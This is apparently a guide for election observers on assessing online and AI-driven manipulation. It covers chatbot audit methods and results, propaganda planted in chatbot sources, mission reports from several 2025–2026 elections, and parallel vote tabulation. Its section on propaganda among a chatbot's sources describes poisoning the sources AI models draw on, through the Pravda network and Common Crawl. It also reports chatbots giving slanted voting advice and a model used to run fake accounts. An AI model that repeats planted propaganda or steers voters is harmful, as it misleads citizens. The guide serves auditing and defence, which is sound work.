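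Shared formats help different groups compare cases. DISARM is an open catalogue that gives a code to each technique operators use, such as creating fake accounts or imitating a news site. The EU's diplomatic service uses it in its annual reports on foreign manipulation, which recorded 505 incidents in 2024. Another format, ABCDE, divides a case into actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect, where "degree" means how far the material spread. It suits election observers fairly well because a mission can fill in the behaviour and leave the actor blank.

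These formats do not make the underlying data comparable. DRI notes that platforms still use different terms for their data and that nobody has done equivalent work to harmonise them. Two groups may also give the same code to very different evidence, one to 40 accounts it checked by hand and the other to 4,000 that a program flagged. Since any operator can create fake accounts or imitate a newspaper, two operations with the same DISARM codes may have nothing else in common.

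## Persuasion in chatbots and private messages

Media monitoring and network analysis depend on public posts, which private conversations with a chatbot or a stranger on WhatsApp don't produce. Two voters who ask a chatbot which party to support may also get different answers. Observers can't sample these conversations afterwards, because the only copies are on the voter's device and perhaps a company's servers.

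Experiments suggest that talking with chatbots can change some people's views, and many voters already use them. *Polistemics* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during the UK's 2024 general election. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that about 10% of people in the United States say they use chatbots to get news, and 60% say they read AI summaries of search results.

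What observers can do depends on who runs the chatbot and whether voters know about it.

| Conversation | Example | What an observer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot gives a poor or slanted answer | It gives an old registration deadline or leaves out a major party | Ask it a set of questions and grade the answers |
| A general chatbot draws on planted propaganda | It cites a fake human rights group as evidence | Grade the answers and trace the sources they cite |
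| A party openly runs its own chatbot | A bot on the party's website explains the manifesto | Question the bot and ask the party how it works |
| A hidden bot poses as a person | A "neighbour" on a messaging app discourages someone from voting | Very little, unless a voter, an insider or a company exposes it |

When a chatbot gives voters a wrong deadline, it is usually an error with no hidden actor behind it. If someone planted the source of a false answer, that person is responsible for the deception, not the chatbot company. A chatbot that a party openly runs is ordinary campaigning, but it could promise lower taxes to a shopkeeper and higher spending to a nurse. Observers can check for this by posing as different kinds of voters and asking the same question each time. They should tell the party about these tests in advance to avoid deceiving it.

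### How to audit a chatbot

NDI's guide describes an audit that a very small team can run from an office:

1. Find out which chatbots people in the country use, and choose several.
2. Write a fixed list of questions and a rubric for grading the answers, then try both out.
3. Put the questions to every chatbot in the same order and in all relevant languages, as close to simultaneously as possible.
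4. Record the date, time, language and model version, and save every answer word for word.
5. Code each answer for accuracy, bias and refusal, and note any sources it cites.
6. Repeat the test, for example every three months in the nine months before the election, and again afterwards if people dispute the result.

The tests need to run close together because a company may update its model at any time, and news published between tests may also change the answers. The questions need a fixed order because an earlier question can affect a later answer in the same conversation. Researchers can avoid that problem by opening a new conversation for each question.

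NDI suggests asking chatbots about voting procedures, the parties' policies, the credibility of the election, and human rights, such as what a voter can do after a rights violation. It recommends more than two grades for accuracy, since an answer may be true but incomplete. Testers should code refusals separately and record any official website the chatbot recommends instead. They should keep voter ID numbers and observers' names out of the questions, because everything they type goes to the company that runs the chatbot.

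### Sri Lanka's local elections of 2025

Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design?* describes an audit of this kind. Between 4 and 7 April 2025, the researchers put 18 questions to four chatbots in English, Tamil and Sinhala. Sixteen questions concerned the electoral process, such as how to vote after losing an identity card. The researchers graded these answers 0 for a refusal, 1 for false or misleading, 2 for partially correct and 3 for correct. Each chatbot gave 48 of them:

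| Chatbot | Refused | False or misleading | Partially correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 | 5 | 6 | 37 |
| Copilot | 0 | 8 | 6 | 34 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 33 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 17 | 4 | 27 |

All four gave wrong lists of the main candidates, often with names from earlier elections. The Election Commission's own website had no current list either, so the companies were only partly to blame.

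The scale gives a refusal 0 and a false answer 1, even though DRI itself considers refusal the safest response when a chatbot might be wrong. Averaging the scores would therefore give a chatbot a higher score for misinforming voters than for refusing to answer, which is a good reason to publish the number of responses in each category.

The chatbots answered correctly most often in Sinhala (71.9%), followed by English (68.8%) and Tamil (64.1%). DRI sees a clear linguistic inequality here, but the gap between Sinhala and Tamil is five answers out of 64, and the published method describes no repeat runs. A more convincing finding is that all four chatbots, when asked in Tamil how to register, advised voters to go to regional offices, which was not possible for this election.

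The other two questions asked which party someone worried about workers' rights or the rights of sexual minorities should support. The researchers graded refusals 0, biased answers 1 and unbiased answers 2. All six of Gemini's answers counted as unbiased, as did four each from ChatGPT and DeepSeek and two from Copilot. With only 24 answers in total, these results are weak evidence of which chatbot is fairest. The bias category was also broad, covering both telling a user which party to choose and leaving out smaller parties.

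### Audits in 2026

In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues ran a much larger audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online manipulation. They asked six chatbots 20 questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish with web search switched on, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions were ordinary questions about voting, and five were leading questions about disputed claims, such as tampering with voter rolls.

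In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61% and 38%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. The chatbots did better on the leading questions, rejecting the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones.

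The pattern of errors can help observers decide whom to contact. Five of the six chatbots gave an outdated Arizona deadline for correcting a signature problem, which suggests that the current rule was hard to find online. Election officials could make it easier to find by improving their website. In Ohio, the share of accurate answers ranged from 30% to 83% depending on the chatbot, so the companies with the least accurate chatbots probably have more to fix.

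Small changes in a question can also change the result. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits of an identification number on their ballot envelope, but officials can check the signature if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. Most voters would not know to ask about the digits, so an audit that asked only direct questions would overestimate how well a chatbot serves them.

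Reported error rates depend heavily on how answers are graded. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The questions also differed from those in the ten-state audit, so comparing the two results does not show whether chatbots got better or worse between May and June.

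Voting advice is harder to grade because no official source has the right answer. Before Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) avoided this problem by giving ChatGPT and Gemini lists of views that exactly matched one party's positions. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) reports ten runs of each test. When the views were those of the governing party, Fidesz, Gemini identified Fidesz as the best match in all ten runs and ChatGPT in five. When the views were those of Tisza, the main challenger, Gemini identified Tisza once and ChatGPT never did. This gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but the test cannot show its cause. A model trained on old data with little about Tisza could give the same answers as one that somebody had deliberately slanted.

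Liberties also asked for percentage matches. For the same list of views, ChatGPT gave one party a 25–35% match in one run and a 60–70% match in another. An observer who asked only once could have reported either range.

Brazil has gone further than most countries by banning chatbots from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) compares seven chatbots' answers in March, before the rule applied, with their answers in May. The researchers used a new free account for each chatbot and a new conversation for each question. The average share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates rose from 66% to 78%.

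That increase came entirely from Meta AI, which went from 0% to 100% after Meta replaced its underlying model in April. The average for the other six fell from 77% to 74%. ITS Rio also counted any ranking as a breach, so a chatbot could break the rule by listing candidates in order of their poll results. ChatGPT broke the rule more clearly in a separate test. AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reports that it named two politicians as the "technically" best options weeks after the rule was announced.

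The Brazilian rule sets no specific penalties, according to AFP. However, under an agreement published by Brazil's federal prosecution service, MPF (2026), prosecutors review ITS Rio's audit reports and contact AI companies about any breaches.

### Propaganda among a chatbot's sources

Propagandists can try to influence a chatbot by filling the web with their material. The chatbot may find a planted page when it searches the web, or a developer may have included the page in the model's training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) explains that a company can block a known site from searches, but removing the site's influence from a trained model would require a full and very expensive retraining.

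DFRLab studied the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use for training, held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This does not prove that any model learned from the articles, because developers filter the archive before training on it. DFRLab also found nearly 10,000 archived pages from a site run by the Doppelgänger campaign, but could not get an older Meta model to reproduce any of the site's articles. The same model completed a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word.

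Researchers disagree about how often planted material reaches users. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of deliberate manipulation in a small test. They ran each question four times on separate computers in Manchester and Bern, according to Ridl, a site that covers Russian politics. Chatbots were more likely to use pro-Kremlin sites on subjects that other sources had barely covered. This pattern is compatible with deliberate manipulation, since a propagandist could choose such subjects on purpose.

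A more recent test by the British think tank Demos used 50 false or misleading claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under EU sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers from five models endorsed the group's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. About 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never available in ChatGPT. The questions also came from the group's own articles, so the test shows how the models answer questions about its claims but not how often voters ask them.

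In the US audit, by contrast, government websites made up 60% of the sources cited for ordinary voting questions, and de la Fuente and colleagues saw no sign of successful manipulation. Established voting rules are hard to target because so much official material covers them, whereas a rumour about a single polling station on the eve of the vote would be much easier to exploit.

Observers auditing a chatbot can save the address of every source it cites and compare the list with known propaganda sites and sanctioned outlets. A match shows that the chatbot cited the site, but not that somebody planted the page to influence chatbots.

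### What an audit misses

An audit records a chatbot's answers to a tester, and most testers use a new account and ask one question. A real user may have months of stored conversations, may have mentioned a religion or job, and may argue with the first answer. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that longer conversations could lead a chatbot to agree with a user's false beliefs, so the chatbots' good results on leading questions are a best case. They also tested five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the public apps.

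Observers can partly correct for this by testing the public app, building up a history on some accounts and asking follow-up questions. They also need to repeat each test. If a chatbot gives a slanted answer one time in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing it. After 30 separate tries, that chance falls to about 4%. But if the slant appears in one conversation in a hundred, the tester would still miss it about three times out of four after 30 tries, and a popular chatbot could give slanted answers to thousands of people.

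Repeated testing won't reveal a bot that the observer doesn't know about. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* mentions an operation, discovered by Anthropic, that used the company's Claude model to manage more than 100 fake accounts. An observer who put election questions to the public version of Claude would have learned nothing about the operation, because the operators gave the model their own instructions.

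### Tip lines, donations and other routes

Messaging apps are the hardest place to observe. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and observers have good reasons not to join private groups. Mass messaging on WhatsApp was a notable feature of Brazil's 2018 presidential election, according to The Brazilian Report. Recipients of a mass message can at least discover that they all got the same text, but they cannot do this if a bot writes a different message to each voter. Observers therefore depend on people who already have lawful access to the conversation or to data about it.

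A tip line is a number or address where voters can forward suspicious messages. Fact-checkers already run tip lines on messaging apps, and a mission could ask to see their anonymised results. If 40 people in one district describe a friendly stranger who raised the same rumour after a few days of small talk, observers have a strong lead. They cannot estimate from these tips how many voters the stranger contacted, because people report only what they notice and a party can organise its supporters to send tips. The person who forwards a message can consent to sharing it, but the other people in the conversation have not consented. The mission should ask only for the relevant passage, remove names and phone numbers, and explain who will see the material and when it will be deleted.

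Donated conversations contain much more, because a volunteer exports a full exchange with a chatbot or a suspicious contact, and an analyst can follow how the argument changed with each reply. Of these methods, only this one captures the effect of a real user's history. It is also the most intrusive, since a chatbot history may reveal an illness, a debt or a voting intention. EU data protection law gives political opinions special protection, so a project there would normally need explicit consent. Volunteers should be able to choose which conversations to give, delete passages on their own device first, and withdraw later. Those who agree will probably differ from other voters unless the mission recruits a random panel. Where the police might seize the files, a mission may be right not to collect them at all.

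A survey of randomly chosen voters can estimate how many people ask chatbots about the election, which ones they use and whether they trust the answers. It is a poor way to measure contact with bots that pose as people, because voters who were fooled cannot report it. People may also be afraid to discuss politics with an interviewer. The survey team should make participation voluntary, store answers separately from names, and avoid publishing results for groups so small that neighbours could identify someone.

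Long-term observers can help where a survey would arrive too late. NDI suggests asking them which political narratives dominate in their area and how synthetic content spreads there, including the platforms and communities involved. They may hear about a WhatsApp campaign from a local journalist or party worker, but these reports are second-hand, and several may come from the same rumour. Observers should say who they are, ask whether they may use what they hear, and leave out details that would identify a source in a small town.

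Companies can see more of this activity than anyone else. NDI recommends asking them for aggregate usage statistics, including how many election questions their chatbots receive. A mission could also ask how many accounts a company has banned for political manipulation in the country. It should not ask for individual conversations, because the users never agreed to let observers read them. The company should also withhold figures that cover only a few people. Because the company decides what counts as an election question, a mission needs that definition along with the total. WhatsApp cannot supply the text of encrypted messages, though it may detect an account that contacts thousands of strangers.

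Few companies have a clear duty to answer such requests. Liberties argues that ChatGPT and Gemini should count as very large search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act, which would subject them to its data access rules, but in April 2026 it said the question was still open. Even a national authority may have no established contact with an AI company. Brazil's electoral court has had agreements with social media platforms since 2018, but Courthouse News reported that it had none with OpenAI and did not expect one in time for the 2026 election. A mission that arrives six weeks before a vote is unlikely to do better, so citizen observers should send their requests months earlier and publish any refusal.

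## What observer missions reported, 2024 to 2026

International missions observed elections in the Philippines, Moldova, Hungary and Serbia between May 2025 and October 2026, and all reported problems in the online campaign. They documented some open behaviour well, such as sudden jumps in candidates' followers and AI-made videos on party pages. They were much vaguer about hidden networks. The one mission that pointed to a foreign source, in Moldova, relied on authorities and journalists to identify it.

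The EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025) gives the fullest description of a sample. For Moldova, the main document is ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova Parliamentary Elections 28 September 2025* (2026), which followed a preliminary statement that the OSCE published the day after the vote. In Hungary, ODIHR and delegations of parliamentarians jointly issued the International Election Observation Mission's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026). For Serbia, ODIHR has published preliminary findings but not yet its final report.

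Two studies by other groups are useful for comparison. The Balkan Free Media Initiative's *Double Attack* (2026) traced a network of accounts in Serbia. The Dutch Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory, which includes the University of Amsterdam and AI Forensics, studied the Netherlands' October 2025 parliamentary election. Its main results appear in EUobserver's *AI-driven digital manipulation ‘tested’ Dutch election integrity, researchers warn*.

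The last column of the table refers to the four findings: synthetic content, coordination, attribution and effect.

| Election and source | Platforms and period | Accounts or posts | On AI | Evidence given | Findings reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, EU Election Observation Mission | Mainly Facebook, 28 March to 11 May 2025 | 2,305 accounts, 99,642 posts | No count of AI-made posts | Follower counts, fact-checks, removal figures | Artificial followers, a partial sign of coordination |
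| Moldova, ODIHR | Social media, August to October 2025 | No number for the unofficial campaign | Deepfakes among the methods "frequently" used | Own monitoring, civil society, police, TikTok | Synthetic content, probable coordination; attribution through others |
| Hungary, International Election Observation Mission | Facebook in both detailed examples, before and during the 2026 campaign | No number beside the finding | "Observed the use of generative AI" | Two labelled videos from official accounts | Synthetic content |
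| Serbia, ODIHR | Online campaign before 25 October 2026 | None in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary | None of the four separately |
| Serbia, Balkan Free Media Initiative | Mainly X, 12 days | 332 accounts, 39,313 messages | Not among the headline figures | Network analysis | Coordination |
| Netherlands, Dutch observatory, as reported by EUobserver | Facebook, TikTok and X, around October 2025 | No total in the news report | Few AI posts, but high engagement on Facebook | Engagement figures, account locations | Synthetic content, signs of coordination |

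### AI videos with and without labels

In Hungary, the International Election Observation Mission described two AI-generated videos. The governing party, Fidesz, posted one on its official Facebook account. It shows a young girl asking after her father, and then his execution, apparently in Ukraine. The other appeared on the account of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. It shows an AI-generated Péter Magyar, the opposition leader, taking a late-night call from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Both posts labelled the video as AI-generated.

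These labels are very strong evidence that the content is synthetic, because the publishers added them, and identifying it did not require a detector. But official accounts posted the videos openly, so the videos are not evidence of a covert operation.

The mission still had good reason to report the labelled videos, because viewers who know that AI made the pictures may still come to believe that Magyar takes instructions from Brussels. The mission went further and wrote of "domestic disinformation", which is a judgment about the message. That is harder to defend than a judgment about how an account behaves, particularly when some viewers will have taken the video as fiction or satire.

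The mission also reported "multiple" AI-generated videos by political actors, including some about alleged plans by Magyar's party, Tisza, to raise taxes or bring back conscription, but it did not say how many videos there were. Democracy Reporting International produced a more useful figure for Germany's 2025 election, finding that about 7% of posts by AfD party accounts on Facebook and Instagram contained AI-generated content. Repeating that count at the next election would show whether the share has grown, though it covers only the party's own accounts and not anonymous pages that support it.

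In Moldova, ODIHR was concerned about unlabeled deepfakes, including one that claimed the price of gas would fall by half in September. Where it cited this example, ODIHR did not explain how anyone had established that it was synthetic.

The wording on Moldova also varied in strength between documents. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) took part in the joint mission and published a press text on its findings.

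| Document on Moldova | How often the accounts or posts used AI videos, troll farms or bots | How certain the wording was about networks |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary statement, main text | "Sometimes" | Posts "appeared" to be coordinated inauthentically |
| PACE press text | "Sometimes" | Stated as fact |
| Final report, executive summary | "Sometimes" | Stated as fact |
| Final report, main text | "Frequently" | Posts "appeared" to be coordinated inauthentically |

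A mission may reasonably choose a stronger word after months of further analysis, but the final report uses "sometimes" in its summary and "frequently" in its main text, so probably neither word was based on a count. ODIHR also applied "frequently" to a list of deepfakes, troll farms "or" automated bots, so the sentence would be true even if most of the posts relied on bots and only a handful contained AI video.

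A journalist who read only the press text would also have missed the word "appeared", which shows that observers suspected the network but had not proved it.

### Suspected networks

ODIHR's monitors in Moldova identified a "far more extensive" unofficial campaign alongside the official one. Many of its posts "appeared to be polarising and coordinated inauthentically across networks of newly created accounts". Some expressed legitimate political opinions, while others appeared to spread disinformation.

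ODIHR counted posts in the official campaign, which was the easiest part to observe. Its monitors classified 644 posts by the governing party, PAS, as pro-EU and 181 as anti-Russian, and six posts by the opposition Patriotic Bloc as pro-Russian. ODIHR considered the unofficial campaign much larger and more worrying, but did not report how many accounts or posts it involved.

ODIHR supported the finding by citing civil society groups whose monitoring it called "more comprehensive" than its own. These groups had reported more than 12,500 problematic posts, accounts and networks to the platforms, and said the platforms had acted on fewer than half. The total is hard to interpret because it combines single posts with whole networks. TikTok published much larger figures, including the removal of more than 100,000 fake accounts, but outsiders could not check how it had identified them. Meta, Alphabet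 and Telegram did not respond when the mission asked to meet them.

ODIHR also found that Moldovan law and official guidelines contained no criteria for identifying coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It recommended that the authorities ask parties to agree on a code of conduct that could clarify which campaign methods and network features count as inauthentic. That would also help observers. When reporting its own finding, ODIHR mentioned that the accounts were new but did not explain how many features accounts had to share before it called them a network.

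The EU mission to the Philippines made a narrower but better-supported finding about candidates' Facebook followers. It recorded follower counts over 44 days and presented four cases in which the count grew by more than a million. Some candidates gained 100,000 followers overnight. The analysts concluded that campaign activity could not explain the growth in those four cases. After the election, they repeated the analysis on their full database and found larger manipulations.

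One candidate for a council seat in Taguig, near Manila, averaged 122 impressions per post before gaining new followers and about ten times as many afterwards. The increase does not prove that more voters saw the posts, since the new followers could have generated some of the activity. It also does not show who paid for the followers or whether AI ran any of the accounts. But the mission could defend the basic finding, because anyone with the same daily counts could repeat the calculation.

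This worked because the evidence was on accounts the mission already followed. The same was true of political advertising, where the mission used public advertising data to find 54 advertisements for Senate candidates still running on Facebook during the two days of campaign silence before the vote. A network that never interacted with an account the mission followed would have left no comparable evidence in the data.

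Of the two Serbian sources, one is a network study and the other, ODIHR's summary, is a general observation. The summary says that "an online environment marked by inflammatory rhetoric and information manipulation", coupled with biased media coverage, hampered voters' access to reliable information. It does not separate the effect of the online material from that of the biased coverage, and it gives no example of the manipulation.

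The Balkan Free Media Initiative, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, identified 332 inauthentic accounts in 97 clusters. The accounts promoted Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, and attacked independent news outlets, especially N1 and Nova.rs. The clusters averaged three or four accounts, each sending about ten messages a day. An analyst who found one cluster would see only a few active supporters of the president, and would have to connect many clusters to recognise an operation.

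The initiative campaigns for media freedom, so it has an interest in exposing attacks on independent outlets. It would help if other researchers could examine the list of accounts. Also, a network's praise for Vučić does not establish that he or his party controls it. Still, the study gives skeptical readers numbers and a method to question, which ODIHR's phrase does not. The phrase is consistent with the existence of this network but does not confirm it.

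### Naming the operator

ODIHR wrote that authorities and investigative journalists in Moldova had "credibly identified" Russia as the origin of a network coordinating vote-buying and disinformation. The mission accepted their conclusion by calling it credible, but did not claim to have reached it independently.

Some of the evidence was of a kind observers cannot obtain. The police reported schemes involving more than 138,000 accounts and transactions, and the authorities linked the network to accounts at the Russian bank Promsvyazbank. Payment records can be strong evidence for attribution, but these payments mainly concern vote-buying, and investigators would still need to connect them to the people who made the deepfakes. The BBC, Bloomberg and others published investigations that also covered disinformation.

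The authorities also had a political interest, because the governing party was competing in the election. ODIHR reported complaints from some opposition politicians that the campaign against disinformation labelled their ordinary opposition a "threat to peace". It also observed that some civil society advertising appeared to target particular opposition parties. ODIHR was right to include both points, because a mission that repeats a government's account of foreign interference should tell readers who objects to it, even when the account is probably correct.

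In Hungary, the mission could not rely on the authorities in this way. The government accused the EU and Ukraine of interfering but presented no public evidence during the observation period. Media outlets reported Russian plans to interfere on Orbán's behalf, and the authorities dismissed those reports. The mission concluded that most claims from both sides "remained unsubstantiated", meaning that nobody had shown it enough evidence by the day after the vote, not that the claims were false. Investigators could still substantiate some of them later. The people the mission met were more worried about domestic manipulation than about foreign interference.

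When several bodies seem to agree, they may be relying on some of the same evidence. ENEMO (2025), a network of election monitoring organisations that sent its own mission to Moldova, reported "persistent disinformation and misinformation, including foreign influence". *Parliamentary Election Observation Mission in Moldova 2025*, by BROD, a regional centre for monitoring disinformation, contrasts well-run polling stations with a deeper digital problem. ODIHR cited BROD's work as corroboration, so a reader who treats the two as separate sources could count some of the same evidence twice.

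The overlap was greater in Hungary. PACE reported that its delegation had benefited from ODIHR's long-term observation and media analysis, and that the delegations had written their statement jointly. Its conclusions about AI videos therefore endorse ODIHR's monitoring but add no separate monitoring results.

### What "limited impact" meant in the Philippines

The EU mission's best-known conclusion about the Philippine election was that disinformation had "a limited impact on the online election campaign", worded in the main text as "a limited impact on shaping the election campaign". Both versions describe the effect on the debate, not on votes. The people the mission consulted had expected disinformation to dominate, so "limited" partly means "less than people feared".

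As evidence that the volume was small, the mission noted that two leading fact-checking organisations, Vera Files and Rappler, had reviewed 57 election-related posts during the campaign. That figure depends heavily on how many staff the fact-checkers had and which posts they chose. With more staff, they would probably have reviewed more posts, even if voters had seen the same content.

The removal figures are much larger. The election commission asked Meta to remove 1,326 items, and Meta agreed to 94% of the requests within 24 hours. TikTok removed 4,100 posts for breaking its rules in the six days ending on election day. These numbers could mean that there was little disinformation, or that there was a lot and the platforms dealt with it quickly. The mission's explanation, that official action helped limit the impact, fits the second reading better.

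The 94% figure is the share of the commission's requests that Meta accepted, about 1,246 items. It does not measure the share of false posts that Meta removed, because the mission had no way to know the total. If 1,500 items deserved removal, Meta took down 83% of them at the commission's request, but if 10,000 did, it took down about 12%. A post removed after 20 hours may also have already reached most of its audience.

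Observers also cannot assume that platforms will be equally helpful elsewhere. Moldovan authorities sent the platforms about 1,000 requests and said that most led to no action. They told ODIHR that they had little influence over the companies because Moldova is a small market.

The sample also limits the conclusion. Candidates and parties owned 1,965 of the 2,305 accounts the mission monitored, or 85%, and influencers owned only 168. The selection criteria included a minimum of 3,000 followers, which would exclude most newly created fake accounts. The mission focused mainly on Facebook, followed by YouTube and Instagram, and did some analysis of X and TikTok, although TikTok was the second most popular platform in the country. Candidates also had many support groups on messaging apps, which missions do not monitor.

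If the mission's eight social media monitors and assistants coded all 99,642 posts in that sample by hand, each of them handled about 280 a day for more than six weeks without a day off. That leaves less than two minutes per post in an eight-hour day, which is enough to record the topic and tone but not to investigate a suspicious video.

They listed Google Lens and TinEye as their verification tools. Both are reverse image search services, which are of little help with AI-generated pictures. The social media chapter and its annex chart topics, video lengths and engagement in detail but do not count AI-made posts. The lack of a count does not show that candidates or anonymous supporters made little use of AI.

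*Disinformation had ‘limited impact’ on polls* (Chi, 2025) quotes Lukasz Widla-Domaradzki, the mission's social media analyst, on coordinated inauthentic behaviour: "It is very hard to find." Platform representatives had told the mission that information about it was getting harder to obtain. It was difficult to tell whether a narrative was organic or paid for, and Widla-Domaradzki said that the "full picture" was beyond the mission's scope.

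According to the final report, people the mission interviewed made the similar remark that troll farms have become harder to detect. They explained that operators had decentralised and no longer relied on identical messages and hashtags. Chi, however, attributes the remark to the EU observers themselves. This small difference shows how easily a claim made to observers can be reported as their own finding.

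Instead of "limited impact", the mission could have reported a narrower, less reassuring finding that matched its evidence: "We saw few false claims on the prominent accounts we followed, and Meta accepted most of the commission's removal requests. We could not assess hidden networks."

### The Dutch figure of 23 times

The Dutch researchers found few AI-generated posts about the election. On Facebook, however, the median engagement (likes, comments and shares) for these posts was about 23 times that of other posts, according to EUobserver. On TikTok, posts made without AI got more engagement.

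The 23-fold difference in engagement between AI and non-AI Facebook posts could reflect who published them rather than the use of AI. Suppose that most of the non-AI posts come from minor candidates, whose posts typically get 20 interactions, and most of the AI posts come from one popular page, whose posts typically get 460. The ratio would be 23 even if AI made no difference. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare AI and non-AI posts from the same page, on similar subjects and at about the same time.

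The source of the posts may have mattered. The researchers found that far-right parties and satirical accounts were especially likely to use AI. Democracy Reporting International, which monitored EU elections from 2023 to 2025, found that far-right actors generally had the highest engagement anyway, partly because they posted emotive and divisive material. The news report gives the ratio but not the number of posts or a description of the comparison group, so the figure is best treated as a lead for further research.

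It is also unclear what another widely quoted figure, 74 million views, measures. EUobserver reports that a Facebook page called "We will not press charges against Geert Wilders" published AI-generated content and received 74 million views between June and October 2025. Later in the same article, Pieter van Boheemen, director of one of the participating organisations, says that AI content "produced by political actors" received 74 million views. The two statements agree only if that page accounted for nearly all of those views.

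Either way, the figure is large for a country of about 18 million people, and it shows that a few sources can reach a very large audience. But the same person can view many posts, and a view may last only a second. Some of the attention may also have come from outside the Netherlands. The researchers found 23,000 accounts in Vietnam that engaged with Dutch election content on Facebook. Thousands of them liked posts by the Green politician Frans Timmermans, though this does not establish that he or his party paid for the likes.

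The researchers catalogued all this and still concluded that the election was fundamentally free and fair. The EU mission to the Philippines found relatively little disinformation and reported limited impact. Neither group measured whether anyone changed their vote.

The Dutch result also shows why a mission should publish AI-generated posts' share of views as well as their share of all posts. If 1% of posts are AI-generated but they account for a third of all views, "AI use was limited" fairly describes how much AI material people published but would badly mislead readers about what voters saw.

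### When a mission finds nothing

A negative finding is stronger evidence that there was no operation if the mission was likely to notice one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hidden network is active, and the mission's method would detect an active network one time in five. If the mission finds nothing, the chance that a network is active falls only to about 44%. With a method that would detect an active network nine times in ten, the same finding would lower the chance to about 9%.

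A single mission is also more likely to detect some kinds of activity than others. The team in the Philippines closely followed nearly 1,500 candidate accounts, so a report of no sudden follower growth would have been good evidence that such growth was rare among those candidates. The lack of reports about AI-run accounts with 50 followers each is very weak evidence that they were absent, because the sample excluded them.

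A mission that chooses which platforms to monitor by number of users alone could leave out X and miss a network that is trying to influence journalists. The network in Serbia worked mainly on X. In the Philippines, only about one in ten internet users was on X, but the EU mission noted that the platform remained important to politicians and opinion leaders.

Some missions may have reported no operation because there was none. The Dutch researchers, who were specialists looking for AI, found few AI-generated posts. Democracy Reporting International concluded from six national elections and the 2024 European elections that coordinated inauthentic behaviour and influence from domestic and foreign actors were persistent threats but "limited in quantitative terms", and warned against overestimating them. Its access to data was poor, however. When X refused access, the organisation challenged the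 refusal in a Berlin court, which recognised researchers' right to public data. Better access might have revealed more networks or confirmed that there were few.

Observers could test some of this instead of guessing. The Balkan Free Media Initiative has identified 332 accounts in Serbia. If it shared the list with ODIHR in confidence, ODIHR's analysts could check how many of the 39,313 messages they had collected through their own lists and searches, and whether anybody had noticed them at the time. If they had collected hardly any, ODIHR could say so in its final report and choose a different sample for the next election.

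## Parallel vote tabulation

In a parallel vote tabulation (PVT), observers independently estimate an election result from the official counts at a random sample of polling stations. Because the sample is random, it represents all polling stations, and observers can calculate how far off their estimate is likely to be. Observers who monitor only a list of prominent social media accounts learn little about the rest. WFD's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025) lists two other names for the method, "quick count" and, more recently, "process and results verification for transparency" (PRVT).

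### How observers estimate a result

A PVT usually has six steps:

1. A statistician draws a random sample from the full list of polling stations.
2. A trained observer stays at each sampled station from before it opens until officials have counted the ballots and announced the result.
3. The observer copies the official figures onto a standard form and sends them to a data centre, often as a coded text message.
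4. Clerks check that the figures add up and phone the observer if they don't.
5. Analysts estimate each candidate's national share, with a margin of error.
6. The group compares its estimate with the official result.

The observers don't count ballots themselves or ask anyone how they voted. Exit polls depend entirely on asking, and NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* warns that people are tempted to misreport their vote to a stranger. Unlike a quick count, which measures behaviour, an exit poll therefore measures recollections. The difference is greatest where voters fear the governing party.

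Ordinary observation cannot produce such an estimate either. The Southern African Development Community's mission to Zambia in August 2026 had 17 teams, which visited 277 polling stations on election day (SADC 2026). If each team stayed together, the mission could have watched at most 17 counts.

### The margin of error

For polling stations of equal size, the 95% margin of error is approximately

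m = 1.96 × s / √n

where n is the number of stations in the sample and s is the standard deviation of a candidate's share between stations, in percentage points. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. With 1,000 stations and a standard deviation of 20 points,

m = 1.96 × 20 / √1,000 ≈ 1.2 points.

If a candidate has 54% of the vote in the sample, the range is 52.8% to 55.2%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true figure about 95% of the time.

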